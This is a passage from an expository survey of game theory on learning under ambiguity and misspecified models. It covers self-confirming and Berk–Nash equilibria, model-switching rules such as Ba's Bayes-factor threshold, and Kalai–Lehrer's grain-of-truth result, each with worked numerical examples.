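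The large country can gain by making its behaviour hard to predict. Suppose it ties its decision to something whose odds neither small country knows. In one case it would favour country 2 after peace and punish country 1 after a breakdown, and in the other case the two countries' roles are swapped. Each small country's worst payoff is then 4 from peace and 0 from a breakdown, so both cooperate under the worst-case rule. They also cooperate under the smooth rule with the exponential φ if α is at least about 0.22.

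The threat must also be credible. The large country gets 1 for punishing the country that walked out, 0 for punishing the other, and x for staying neutral. If x is above 1, it will never punish anyone, and the talks fail. In the strictest of the three kinds of equilibrium that Hanany and colleagues define, peace requires x to be at most one half. The large country must be willing to punish either side, so it must think each equally likely to be at fault. It then expects one half from punishing either, and staying neutral can't give it more than that.

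The paper also studies an established firm that sets a low price to look like a firm with lower costs and so deter a newcomer. It gives conditions under which this strategy works for a wider range of beliefs when the newcomer is more averse to ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion may add less than these examples suggest. Hanany and colleagues prove that it can create new equilibria among players who share the same beliefs, but creates none if players may hold any beliefs, including different ones. An ambiguity-averse player acts like someone who averages the models but puts extra weight on those under which they do badly. The two small countries do badly in opposite cases, so they act as if they disagreed about the odds. An observer who sees only their moves could explain peace by ambiguity or by the lack of a common prior, though the two explanations differ in what each country would say about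 the odds.

### The entrant who never finds out

Whether repeated experience of the same situation removes the ambiguity depends on what players' own choices let them observe. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to beliefs that fit everything the player observes while using it, but those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if the player chose a different strategy.

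Suppose entrants and stores come from large populations and meet a new partner each time. Every store would accept an entrant, but every entrant stays out. Each entrant keeps getting a payoff of 0, which is consistent with any belief about what the stores would do. An entrant who thinks that most stores would fight has good reason to stay out and never discovers the mistake. This equilibrium doesn't require any store to plan to fight, unlike the Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out.

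Ambiguity aversion makes this trap easier to fall into. Suppose an entrant thinks that either all stores fight or none do, and puts a weight of 0.3 on fighting. If the entrant averages the two models, it expects 0.4 from entering, so it enters and learns that the stores are peaceful. Under the worst-case rule, it stays out. With the exponential φ, it stays out whenever the weight on fighting exceeds 1/(1 + e^α), which is about 0.27 when α is 1 and 0.12 when α is 2.

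In this game, a player who averaged the models would also stay out if she gave enough weight to the unfavourable ones, so caution adds no new outcome. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which caution does add one. A player can take a safe payoff, say 1.25, or enter one of two guessing games against an opponent who wants the guess to be wrong. In the low-stakes game, a right guess pays 2 and a wrong one pays 1. In the high-stakes game, a right guess pays 4 and a wrong one pays 0.

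A player who averages the models always expects at least 2 from the high-stakes game, by guessing whichever side seems more likely, so no belief can make the safe payoff attractive. The player will not stay in the low-stakes game either, because they learn there that opponents choose each side half the time, which makes the game worth only 1.5.

For an ambiguity-averse player, the low-stakes game has the advantage that its value of 1.5 is known, while the untried high-stakes game might pay 0 if all opponents there choose the other side. With the exponential φ, the player can stay in the low-stakes game for good once α reaches about 0.26. Once α reaches about 2.4, the player can also keep taking the 1.25 and so learn nothing about either game.

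Battigalli and colleagues prove that as ambiguity aversion increases, the set of self-confirming equilibria grows or stays the same, provided players observe their own payoffs. Someone who has used a strategy for a long time knows what it is worth, so ambiguity aversion no longer affects its value to them, but it still lowers the value of strategies they haven't tried. If players learned the same amount whatever they did, this difference would disappear and only Nash equilibria would remain.

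The result depends on excluding randomisation. In the high-stakes game, a player who guesses by tossing a fair coin has an expected payoff of 2 whatever the opponents do, and so has no reason to accept a lower one. Battigalli and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion has no effect on the set of equilibria if players can let any random device decide for them. They exclude such devices because players would need a way to commit to following the result.

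It also matters that these players care only about the current round. An entrant who expected to meet many stores could test one, losing at most 1, and might then gain 1 from each of the others. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) study an ambiguity-averse decision maker who does experiment deliberately, and derive self-confirming strategies as outcomes of that process.

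### When every model may be wrong

A player who uses the worst-case or smooth rule is unsure which model is right but assumes that one of them is. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci developed a decision rule for players who also worry that none of the models is right, and separated this worry from ambiguity aversion. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani uses a version of their rule in which the worry changes with experience.

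For each model q, Lanzani's player imagines an opponent, nature, who can replace q with any other distribution p but pays a penalty for moving away from q. The player calculates

the minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + R(p‖q)/λ]

and then averages the results over the models, with the usual weights. R is relative entropy, a measure of how easily data would distinguish p from q. The number λ measures the worry. When it is close to 0, the penalty is so large that the player simply trusts the models. When it is very large, the player considers only the worst outcome that the models allow.

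X might have only one model, in which Y answers a 0 with a 1 and copies a 1 with probability 0.6. If X trusts this model, picking 1 is worth 2.8. With λ = 1, picking 1 is worth only about 1.84, which is the lowest total of expected payoff and penalty under any distribution. Y copies a 1 only 7% of the time in that worst distribution. Picking 0 is worth 2 in both cases, and X switches from 1 to 0 when λ rises above about 0.78.

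This worry is limited, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under the model. If X's models are that Y certainly copies and that Y certainly does the opposite, λ has no effect, because each model gives zero probability to any other behaviour.

Lanzani makes λ proportional to how badly the models have explained the past. After t rounds, the player finds the highest probability that any model in the set assigns to the observed history, and the highest that any distribution in a much broader set assigns to it. The player divides the second probability by the first, takes the logarithm, and divides that by ct to get the new λ. The constant c is small for a player who worries easily.

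Suppose X plays many rounds against new opponents, only 30% of whom copy a 1. Picking 1 is then really worth 1.9, less than the certain 2 from picking 0. An X who never doubted the model would still pick 1 forever. A worried X finds that the model predicts replies to a 0 perfectly but replies to a 1 badly, so each 1 tends to add to the worry and each 0 reduces it. If X's behaviour settles into stable frequencies, λ must settle at the level where X is indifferent between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1, X then picks 1 in about 43% of rounds and averages 1.96. With c = 0.01, X picks 1 in about 4% of rounds and averages almost 2.

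Lanzani proves that in any decision problem of this kind, a small enough c guarantees a long-run average payoff close to what the player could secure against every possible outcome. With such a c, the player also loses almost nothing when one of the models is nearly right, except through self-confirming beliefs, which affect ordinary players too. Ordinary averaging can fail to secure that long-run payoff, and always using the worst-case rule can lose more when a model is nearly right.

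The long-run result also depends on how quickly players lose faith in their models:

- Lenient players put most failures down to chance. If their behaviour settles on an action that the models don't fully explain, they end up averaging over the models that fit best.
- Demanding players expect even short runs of data to match the theory. In the same circumstances they end up using the worst-case rule.
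- Players who follow Lanzani's formula keep a moderate worry that depends on the remaining misfit, and they may alternate between bold and cautious actions without end.

Lanzani uses the last case to explain cycles in monetary policy. In the model, a central bank understands the effects of a cautious policy well, gains confidence and turns aggressive. It then sees more variable inflation than it expected and becomes cautious again. Taxpayers provide some evidence too. Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky found that around 40% of people had beliefs that fit a rule of thumb treating a progressive tax as a flat one, but that 20% fewer acted on it. Lanzani attributes this to people relying less on a model that keeps failing to explain their tax bills.

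More worry doesn't always lead to better decisions. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer fails to realise that sellers who ask for more tend to have better goods, and so bids too little. The buyer worries because the evidence doesn't fit their model, but this worry makes bidding nothing more attractive, which worsens the original mistake.

### Plans that players later abandon

The main objection to these rules is that they can make a player's choices inconsistent over time. An urn with three colours shows how. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet pays 10 if it wins. Klibanoff and colleagues use bets of this kind, also from Ellsberg:

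| | Pays on | Known chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | 1/3 |
| | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second choice | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

An ambiguity-averse person bets on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. This combination violates Savage's sure-thing principle. In each choice, yellow pays the same whichever bet the person takes, so it shouldn't affect whether red or black is better.

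Now suppose that someone draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the person choose between red and black. The two earlier choices have become the same choice. In *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, Kajii and Ui (2003) have players apply Bayes' rule to each probability in the set, after which they may discard some. If the person keeps them all, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The worst-case rule therefore favours red, even for someone who had planned to bet on black or yellow. The original plan guaranteed a two-thirds chance of winning, but switching to red guarantees only one third. A person who foresaw this would pay not to hear the announcement, which a lone player who averages the probabilities would never do.

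The objection matters in games such as the centipede, where players move several times and learn between moves, but it does not affect X, who moves once and learns nothing beforehand.

A player can accept the conflict and plan around it by predicting their own later choices, treating them as fixed and choosing the best move now. Hanany and colleagues object that such a player may turn down useful information. In one of their games, the player sometimes makes a move that gives a lower payoff in every possible case than another available plan.

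They propose changing how players update instead. They require each strategy to be the best available both before play and at every later decision, and they prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Players act as if they followed a modified Bayes' rule that multiplies each model's weight by φ′(expected payoff before the news)/φ′(expected payoff after it), where φ′ is the slope of φ and both payoffs assume that the player keeps to the plan. For a player who averages the models, φ′ is constant, so the rule is the ordinary Bayes' rule.

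Suppose the person in the three-colour urn example gives equal weight to two models, one with no black balls and one with no yellow balls, and uses the exponential φ with α = 0.3. After the announcement, ordinary Bayesian updating gives the model with no black balls a weight of 25%. Under the modified rule, its weight is about 71% if the person had planned to bet on red and 4% if the plan was to bet on black or yellow. Each plan remains the best choice after the announcement, so the person has no reason to avoid hearing it.

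The drawback is that the same news about the same urn leads to different beliefs, depending on which bets were on offer. Siniscalchi has criticised this kind of updating, arguing that ambiguity should concern information, not payoffs. Hanany and colleagues reply that a player compares strategies using only one belief at a time, so the rest of the game can be analysed as usual. They accept that the rule is unsuitable for studying learning separately from decisions.

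For the worst-case rule, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of probabilities to those for which updating each probability by Bayes' rule never overturns a plan. This excludes the set for the three-colour urn. The restriction can be severe in games. Hanany and colleagues cite a result by Andrew Ellis which implies that players who have private types and share a single set of this kind cannot be ambiguity averse before play begins.

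Battigalli and colleagues avoid the problem in their main analysis by having players commit in advance to a complete strategy, which a device then carries out. Without the device, players can follow only plans that they will still want to follow at each later decision. Battigalli and colleagues report that greater ambiguity aversion still never removes a self-confirming equilibrium if each player moves at most once, but that it can do so in longer games.

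## Testing models and replacing them

A player who averages the models in a set, or judges each action by its worst case among them, never changes the set. If the true probabilities lie outside it, no amount of evidence will lead the player to add them. Other proposals let players replace a model that has failed, but these proposals differ on what counts as failure.

### Keeping one wrong model set

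Suppose X plays many rounds of the two-stage game against new opponents, 90% of whom do the opposite of X and 10% of whom copy X. X wrongly believes that opponents ignore X's move, so that every reply is a 1 with the same probability θ. X estimates θ from past replies. Philippe Jehiel has studied errors of this kind as analogy-based reasoning, in which a player groups several of an opponent's decisions and expects the same behaviour in all of them.

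X thinks that picking 0 is worth 3 − θ and picking 1 is worth 1 + 3θ, so X picks 1 when its estimate of θ is above one half. X can't settle on either move. If X always picks 0, 90% of the replies are 1s, so the estimate rises towards 0.9 and 1 looks better. If X always picks 1, the estimate falls towards 0.1 and 0 looks better.

To predict what such a player ends up doing, theorists need a measure of how badly a model fits. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy. If an event has a true probability of θ* and the model gives it θ, the divergence is

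KL(θ*‖θ) = θ* log(θ*/θ) + (1 − θ*) log((1 − θ*)/(1 − θ))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average amount by which one observation favours the truth over the model, on a logarithmic scale, and it is 0 only if the two agree. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on whichever of the models they consider have the lowest divergence, even when all of them are wrong. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin. Someone who considers only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% as the chance of heads becomes certain of 60%, but someone who considers only 25% and 75%, which fit equally well, swings forever between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other.

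Berk's data did not depend on what anyone did. In a game they do, and in 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined an equilibrium that takes this into account. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy σ is a best reply to a belief that gives weight only to the models θ with the lowest value of

the sum over moves a of σ(a) × KL(true outcomes after a ‖ outcomes after a under θ)

The strategy determines which data the player sees, the data determine the belief, and the strategy has to be optimal given that belief. If X picks 1 with probability p, the sum is (1 − p) KL(0.9‖θ) + p KL(0.1‖θ), which is lowest when θ is 0.9 − 0.8p, the overall share of 1s among the replies. X uses both moves only if θ is one half, which requires p to be one half too. X then expects 2.5 from either move but gets 2.1 from picking 0 and 1.3 from picking 1. The average is 1.7, compared with 2.1 for always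 picking 0.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player's beliefs match everything the player sees, but X's beliefs don't match what X sees, and the divergence stays at about 0.37 per round. X could find the mistake by sorting the replies according to X's own moves, but X's model set contains no model in which the replies depend on those moves.

If play converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. When several models fit equally well, Berk's theorem also does not determine which of them a player comes to believe. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Jin (2026) finds that when the set of best-fitting models is a continuum, Bayesian updating favours explanations that need fewer coincidences. A worker with poor results might conclude that she has no ability, or that she is able but her circumstances exactly cancel out her ability. Exact cancellation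 fixes two numbers rather than one, so fewer of the models near it fit almost as well. The odds of no ability against exact cancellation therefore grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations, even though the best versions of the two explanations fit equally well. Jin uses this result to rule out Berk–Nash and self-confirming equilibria that rely on needlessly contrived beliefs.

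All of this theory takes the set of models as given. Esponda and Pouzo describe research on how people choose their models, and which wrong models persist, as only now emerging.

### Rejecting a hypothesis

Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave one of the earlier rules for replacing models in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player holds a single hypothesis about how the opponent behaves and plays a nearly best reply to it, with a small chance of making other moves. Now and then the player tests the hypothesis by comparing it with the opponent's behaviour over a fixed number of rounds. If the gap is within a set tolerance, the player keeps the hypothesis. Otherwise the player replaces it with a new one drawn at random.

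In the two-stage game, X's hypothesis consists of two numbers, q for the chance of a 1 after a 0 and r for the chance of a 1 after a 1. The true values for the opponents above are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose X draws q and r at random between 0 and 1, accepts an error of up to 0.1 in each, and runs tests long enough that luck hardly matters. One draw in 25 then passes. Every hypothesis that passes has q of at least 0.8 and r of at most 0.2, so X picks 0 under all of them. X still needs to pick 1 occasionally to test r, even though those choices look like mistakes.

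Foster and Young proved that the players are near a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game for any desired share of the time short of all of it, provided that their replies are close enough to the best, their tests are strict enough and their samples are long enough. Players soon reject bad hypotheses and only rarely reject a good one by chance, after which the search starts again. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs. The search is slow because nothing guides it. When both players have to guess, each one's new hypothesis also changes the behaviour that the other is trying to describe, and play settles only when both hold good hypotheses at once.

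Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 rule keeps the threshold but makes the choice of a replacement less random. The player ranks the possible models by weight and uses only the top one, updating it by Bayes' rule. If an event occurs whose probability under this model was below the threshold, the player goes back to the full list, multiplies each model's weight by the probability it assigned to the event, and adopts the model with the highest result.

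Competitors in the chain store game might have two models of the store. In the peaceful model, which has a weight of 0.9, the store fights 5% of entrants. In the aggressive model, which has a weight of 0.1, it fights 90% of them. The competitors start with the peaceful model and review it if the events so far had a probability below 1% under that model. The first competitor enters and the store fights. This had a probability of 5%, so the second competitor keeps the peaceful model and enters, and the store fights again. Two fights had a probability of only 0.25%, which triggers a review. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability of two fights gives 0.9 × 0.0025, or about 0.002, for the peaceful model and 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.081, for the aggressive one. The remaining competitors therefore adopt the aggressive model and stay out.

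Competitors who averaged the two models would have learned faster. After the first fight, they would give the aggressive model a weight of two thirds and put the probability of another fight at about 62%, so the second competitor would stay out. Both groups are easy to exploit because neither considers why the store is fighting. With Selten's payoffs, a store that always accepts entry earns 40. A store that fights twice and then collects 5 from each of the other 18 towns earns 90. Against competitors who average, it needs only one fight and earns 95.

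A fixed threshold also causes a problem as evidence accumulates. If a model gives even odds to a fight in each town, any exact record of seven entries has a probability of 1 in 128, which is below 1%. The competitors would reject this model after seven entries whatever the store had done, even if the model were true.

### Switching when a rival fits better

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, avoids this problem by comparing models. The player has two theories, each a set of models with starting weights. (Ba calls a theory a model.) The player acts on one theory at a time, updates the weights within each by Bayes' rule, and tracks the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the whole history under the rival theory divided by its probability under the current one. If the Bayes factor rises above a threshold, the player switches. The player switches back only if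 there is equally strong evidence in the other direction. An unlikely history alone does not cause a switch, because it may be just as unlikely under the rival theory.

Suppose X starts with the theory that opponents ignore X's move, and gives equal weight to 25%, 50% and 75% as the chance of a 1. The rival theory is that opponents do the opposite of X 90% of the time, which is true. The threshold is 20, a level that statisticians have suggested for "strong evidence", and X picks 0 when indifferent. In the following run, every opponent does the opposite of X, which has a 59% chance of happening over five rounds:

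| Round | X picks | Y picks | Chance of Y's reply, current theory | Chance of Y's reply, rival | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 26.7 |

The first reply makes X think that 1s are common, so X picks 1 in the second round and gets a 0. This brings X's estimate back to one half, and the cycle repeats. After the fifth round, the Bayes factor passes 20 and X switches models. X now expects 2.1 from picking 0 and 1.3 from picking 1, so X picks 0.

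### Wrong theories that survive

Ba asks which theories can survive every possible rival, meaning that a player who starts with the theory has some chance of eventually keeping it forever. A theory can survive from at least some starting weights if and only if it leads to a self-confirming equilibrium that its user has some chance of reaching and never leaving. This result holds for any threshold. X's original theory cannot survive every rival, because none of its members predicts the replies correctly after either move. However stubborn X is, some rival will keep displacing the theory. That rival can be almost identical to the old theory, because shifting all of a theory's predictions slightly towards the truth makes it fit better in the long run.

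An entrant who stays out because it expects price wars never observes how stores treat entrants. All theories about that treatment make the same predictions about what it does observe, so the Bayes factor stays at 1. The entrant therefore keeps its wrong theory even if the rival theory is exactly true.

Self-confirming mistakes can also make some biases more durable than others. Ba gives the example of an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Sales bring in (effort + talent) × demand, plus noise, and effort a costs a(a + 0.5). The true values of talent and demand are 1 and 2, so the best effort is 1.

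An overconfident artist who believes that her talent is 2 blames poor sales on weak demand and works less. At an effort of 0, her average sales are 2, which fits her theory perfectly if demand is 1, and at that demand no effort is worthwhile. She therefore earns 2 instead of 2.5. An underconfident artist who believes that her talent is 0 cannot settle on one level of effort. An effort of 1 brings in 4, which suggests to her that demand is 4 and that an effort of 2 is best. An effort of 2 brings in 6, which suggests that demand is 3 and that an effort of 1 is best. No single level of demand explains both results, so she will eventually give up her theory if she considers the true one.

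Survival also depends on starting weights. Under some technical conditions, a theory survives every rival only if its self-confirming members have a combined starting weight of at least 1 divided by the threshold, which is 5% for a threshold of 20. If a broad theory includes the truth but gives it a weight of only 3%, the Bayes factor in favor of a rival that consists of the truth alone approaches 1/0.03, or about 33. This exceeds 20, so the player abandons the broad theory. A narrow wrong theory can survive when a broad correct one would not, because it can have all its weight on self-confirming members. This requires players' actions to affect the outcomes they see. Otherwise, only a theory that includes the truth could survive every rival.

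Acting on a theory can also keep a person from gathering the evidence that would support it. In another of Ba's examples, a person chooses between two tasks that each succeed half the time. The person's theory gives the first task a 50% chance of success with good luck and 30% with bad luck, and gives the second task 40% in either case. The rival theory is true, and the threshold for switching is only 1.1. Someone who was sure of having good luck would do the first task forever and find the theory confirmed. But a person might instead start with even odds on good luck. If the first attempt succeeds, the Bayes factor is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the person switches to the rival. If it fails, the person suspects bad luck and moves to the second task. That task reveals nothing about luck and succeeds more often than the theory predicts, so the person eventually switches to the rival as well.

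### Too many rivals

Comparing more theories can make a player worse off. In Ba's example, a player starts with the true theory, that K outcomes are equally likely whatever the player does. One outcome is a disaster, and the player can pay for a precaution that doesn't help. Each of K rival theories agrees with the true one if the player takes the precaution. If the player doesn't take it, each rival predicts that a particular outcome is very likely and exaggerates the risk of disaster.

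With a threshold of 20 and 22 outcomes, the player is certain to switch after one round. Every outcome has a probability of about 95% or more under one of the rival theories, but its true probability is 1/22, so the Bayes factor is about 21 or higher. The player then starts paying for the precaution. From that point on, all the theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the player switch back. The player has so many theories that one of them is bound to match a chance outcome, which statisticians call overfitting.

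Ba shows that the original result about surviving theories holds again if the threshold, α, is higher than the number of rivals, K. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021), an earlier version of the paper, uses Jean Ville's inequality, which helps explain why. If the current theory is true, the chance that a given rival's Bayes factor ever rises above α is at most 1/α. The chance that any of the K rivals does so is therefore at most K/α, which is below 1 when α is above K. A player who considers a thousand theories must then require much stronger evidence before each switch, and will keep a bad theory for longer.

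### Opponents who know that a player will switch

Ba's player faces outcomes that follow fixed probabilities, but an opponent may want to influence which theory the player adopts, as the store did when it fought the first two entrants. Bonomi (2024), in *The Disagreement Dividend*, gives a friendlier example in which two engineers work on a project for two periods. An optimist believes effort e produces a breakthrough with probability e. A sceptic believes effort is useless, but changes their mind after seeing a breakthrough. Each engineer benefits from the other's breakthroughs.

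If the optimist would normally choose an effort of 0.4 and values a colleague's breakthrough as much as her own, working with a sceptic raises her first-period effort to 0.56, because an early success would persuade the sceptic to start working. The sceptic contributes nothing until then, so this pair still produces less than two optimists would. But the mixed pair produces more if the optimist values a colleague's breakthroughs at more than about 2.9 times her own. Because the sceptic's rule for changing models affects the optimist's incentives, a theorist who left it out would predict the wrong effort.

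### When the better fit earns less

All these rules choose models by how well they predict, but a player who wants a high payoff might prefer to choose them by the payoffs they lead to. Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, illustrate the difference with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Alice wins a dollar for each correct guess but considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 45% or 90%. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.127 and 0.154, so Bayesian updating leads her to the 45% model. She then bets on tails every time and wins an average of 30 cents per toss. If she used the 90% model, she would bet on heads and win an average of 70 cents, even though that model fits worse.

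The same thing can happen in the two-stage game. Suppose that Ys always answer a 0 with a 1, and copy a 1 half the time. Picking 1 is then worth 2.5 to X and picking 0 is worth 2. X considers only two models of how often opponents copy a 1:

| X's model | Divergence from the truth | X's best move under the model | X's actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a 1 30% of the time | 0.087 | 0 | 2 |
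| Copy a 1 75% of the time | 0.144 | 1 | 2.5 |

If X begins with the 75% model and picks 1, the log Bayes factor shifts towards the 30% model by an average of 0.057 per round. After about 53 rounds, the Bayes factor reaches 20, and X switches models, starts picking 0 and loses half a point per round. The loss is permanent because both models predict the same reply to a 0 and X no longer sees any replies to a 1. The 30% model is less wrong than the 75% model, which had led X to the better move, but it is on the other side of one third, where X's best move changes.

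In a misspecified Nash equilibrium, the concept that Massari and Newton propose, a player may use only moves that are best replies under at least one of the player's models. Among those moves, the player uses the one with the highest true payoff, given what the others do. Alice bets on heads and X picks 1. The beliefs serve only to limit the available moves, and this can still be costly. In one of their examples, Alice chooses a column and Bob a row, and each cell gives Alice's payoff first:

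| | Alice: a1 | Alice: a2 | Alice: a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: b1 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Bob: b2 | 1, 0 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Bob: b3 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Alice has no model in which Bob plays b3 often enough, she never plays a3. If Bob has no model in which Alice plays a2 often enough, he never plays b2. Without a3 and b2, Alice always does better with a1 and Bob with b1, so they get 2 each. The pair a3 and b3, which is also a Nash equilibrium of the full game, would have given them 5 each.

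Massari and Newton also describe how players could learn such an equilibrium. After each outcome, their rule multiplies a model's weight by e raised to the payoff that the model's recommended action would have earned. Bayesian updating instead multiplies the weight by the probability the model gave to that outcome. After seven heads and three tails, following the 90% model would have earned 7 and following the 45% model 3, so the odds in favour of the 90% model grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Bayesian updating would shift the odds towards the 45% model by a factor of about 1.3.

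In a later paper, *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, Massari and Newton let the player care about both goals, with a weight of α on the payoff and 1 − α on the average log-probability that the model gives to what happens. In the coin example, an α of just over 6% is enough to make the 90% model the better choice. That figure depends on the units of the payoff, and falls below 0.1% if Alice counts her winnings in cents.

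Massari and Newton also argue that Berk–Nash equilibrium treats a decision maker as two selves, one that maximises the payoff given the beliefs and one that maximises the fit given the actions. In their main example, a monopolist switches between two prices because it believes they are equally profitable, although one is clearly better. X has the same problem when X thinks that opponents ignore X's move. X could keep the belief that θ is one half and always pick 0, which would raise the average payoff from 1.7 to 2.1 without worsening the fit. They quote the natural reply that Berk–Nash equilibrium is a prediction of where learning leads, not a recommendation of what to aim for. If X always picked 0 and kept updating, X would stop believing that θ is one half.

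### Selection in a population

Successful models may spread without anyone deliberately comparing payoffs. In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023), each generation estimates its models from the previous generation's experience, and models whose users earn more become more common. A few people then adopt a larger set of models. Their models may fit the data better and still die out, if the better fit leads to a worse action. This would happen in a population of Xs who all use the 75% model. Newcomers who also consider the 30% model would believe it, pick 0 and earn 2, while everyone else earned 2.5.

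Adding models to the set can change a population in two ways. People who use a new model may earn more and multiply. Or they may earn no more than the others but try a different action, and users of the old model learn from the results that they could do better. Neither kind of change can upset a self-confirming equilibrium, as in Ba's theory, because no new model can improve on a perfect fit. Other errors are harder to sustain when people have different preferences, because they then choose different actions even if they share a model, and the data provide more evidence about what each action does.

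In these settings, a person's payoff does not depend on how others respond to that person's model. When it does, a wrong model can outperform the correct one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies a society with two groups that use different models and meet at random to play a game. People can recognise an opponent's group. The analysis includes an "illusion of control", the belief that the result depends only on one's own strategy.

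Suppose Y has this illusion in the two-stage game, and X can tell. Y has found that doing the opposite of X brings 2 and copying X brings 3. The payoffs differ because X picks 0 against Ys who do the opposite and 1 against Ys who copy. Y concludes that copying is the better plan and sticks to it. A Y with the correct model would still be tempted to answer a 1 with a 0, so X picks 0 and this Y gets 2. The illusion works as a commitment and, like one, gains Y nothing if X cannot tell the two groups apart.

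A fixed false belief could serve the same purpose in a single game. But people who face several different games may need a different commitment in each, and a belief that never changes cannot provide them. Under conditions identified by He and Libgober, only a wrong model that still learns from data can displace the correct one. The success of such a model may also depend on how common it is. People who use it can lose to everyone while they are rare, then do better than others once they mostly meet each other, because they learn more useful false beliefs from those meetings.

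### Would an ideal Bayesian need these rules?

The rules make different demands on what a player knows:

| Rule | What the player needs |
|---|---|
| Foster and Young | A record of the opponent's moves and a way to draw from the whole range of hypotheses |
| Ortoleva | Weights on all the alternatives, and the probability each gave to the surprise |
| Ba | The full history and its probability under both theories |
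| Massari and Newton | What every model's recommended action would have earned |
| Selection in a population | Nothing about other models, but many people who use different ones |

Massari and Newton's requirement is easy to meet when players guess coin tosses, since everyone can see what the other guess would have earned. It is harder to meet in the two-stage game, because an X who picks 0 doesn't learn how Y would have answered a 1 and so needs to watch other people play.

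An ideal Bayesian who has all the theories in mind from the start, and can do the calculations, needs none of these rules. With equal starting weights on two theories, the Bayes factor equals the Bayesian's odds on the rival, so a threshold of 20 means ignoring the rival until its probability passes 95%. In the run of five rounds above, an X who averaged the two theories would have picked 0 from the start, because its expected payoff was 2.3, compared with 1.9 for picking 1. Ba's player picked 1 in the second and fourth rounds and lost 0.8 each time, on average. No switching rule can improve on averaging by the Bayesian's own probabilities, because any such rule is a plan for what to do after each history, and the Bayesian has already compared all such plans.

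Ba replies that people cannot assign sensible probabilities to every theory of the world, especially to theories that fundamentally contradict each other, such as the sun going round the earth and the earth going round the sun. This limit on the range of models a player considers explains why a real person would switch models, but it gives a player without the limit no reason to switch. Even the examples in which a player earns less by Bayesian updating depend on the player considering only a few models. If Alice gave some weight to every possible chance of heads, she would learn that the chance is 70% and bet on heads.

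The exception is an event with probability zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined. Ortoleva's rule with a threshold of zero defines beliefs after such an event, but so does a conditional probability system, which involves no test.

It may be hard to tell from behaviour alone which kind a player is. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, finds that many updating rules that look non-Bayesian produce the same behaviour as Bayes' rule applied to wrong beliefs.

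Foster and Young's players draw new hypotheses from a distribution that covers the whole range of hypotheses. A Bayesian could use that distribution as a prior and average over the hypotheses. But each hypothesis describes an opponent whose behaviour follows a stable pattern, while the actual opponent also tests hypotheses and sometimes replaces them. To do without tests, a Bayesian would need a prior that gives some weight to how the opponent actually learns, including how the opponent reacts to the Bayesian's own moves.

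## Learning from a prior over every strategy an opponent might use

A strategy for a repeated game gives a move, or a probability for each move, after every possible record of play, so an opponent's strategy also describes how the opponent learns. A player without limits could put a prior weight on every such strategy, and Bayes' rule would then seem to make tests and switching rules unnecessary. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this approach works if the prior gives some weight to what the opponents actually do. Rational players have great difficulty meeting that condition when they face each other.

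### A grain of truth

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, the same players play the same game in every round, without end. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move, starts with a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best reply to it. Payoffs in later rounds count for less. The prior contains a grain of truth if it has the form

α × (the opponent's actual strategy) + (1 − α) × (anything else)

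where α is above zero.

Even a tiny α is enough for good predictions. Suppose the opponent does not randomise and α is one in a million. The player's belief gives the actual record of play a probability of at least one in a million, however long the record becomes. Each time the player gives the opponent's actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record falls by at least half. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so the player can make at most 19 forecasts this poor in the entire game. If the opponent does randomise, the player instead learns the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

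When every player has a grain of truth and plays a best reply, play eventually comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

The predictions become accurate only along the path that play takes, so a grain of truth does not help an entrant who wrongly expects price wars. Suppose an entrant who cares only about the current round assigns probability 0.7 to the store always fighting and 0.3 to it always accepting. The entrant expects −0.4 from entering and stays out forever, even if the store would have accepted. Play then matches the Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection rules out.

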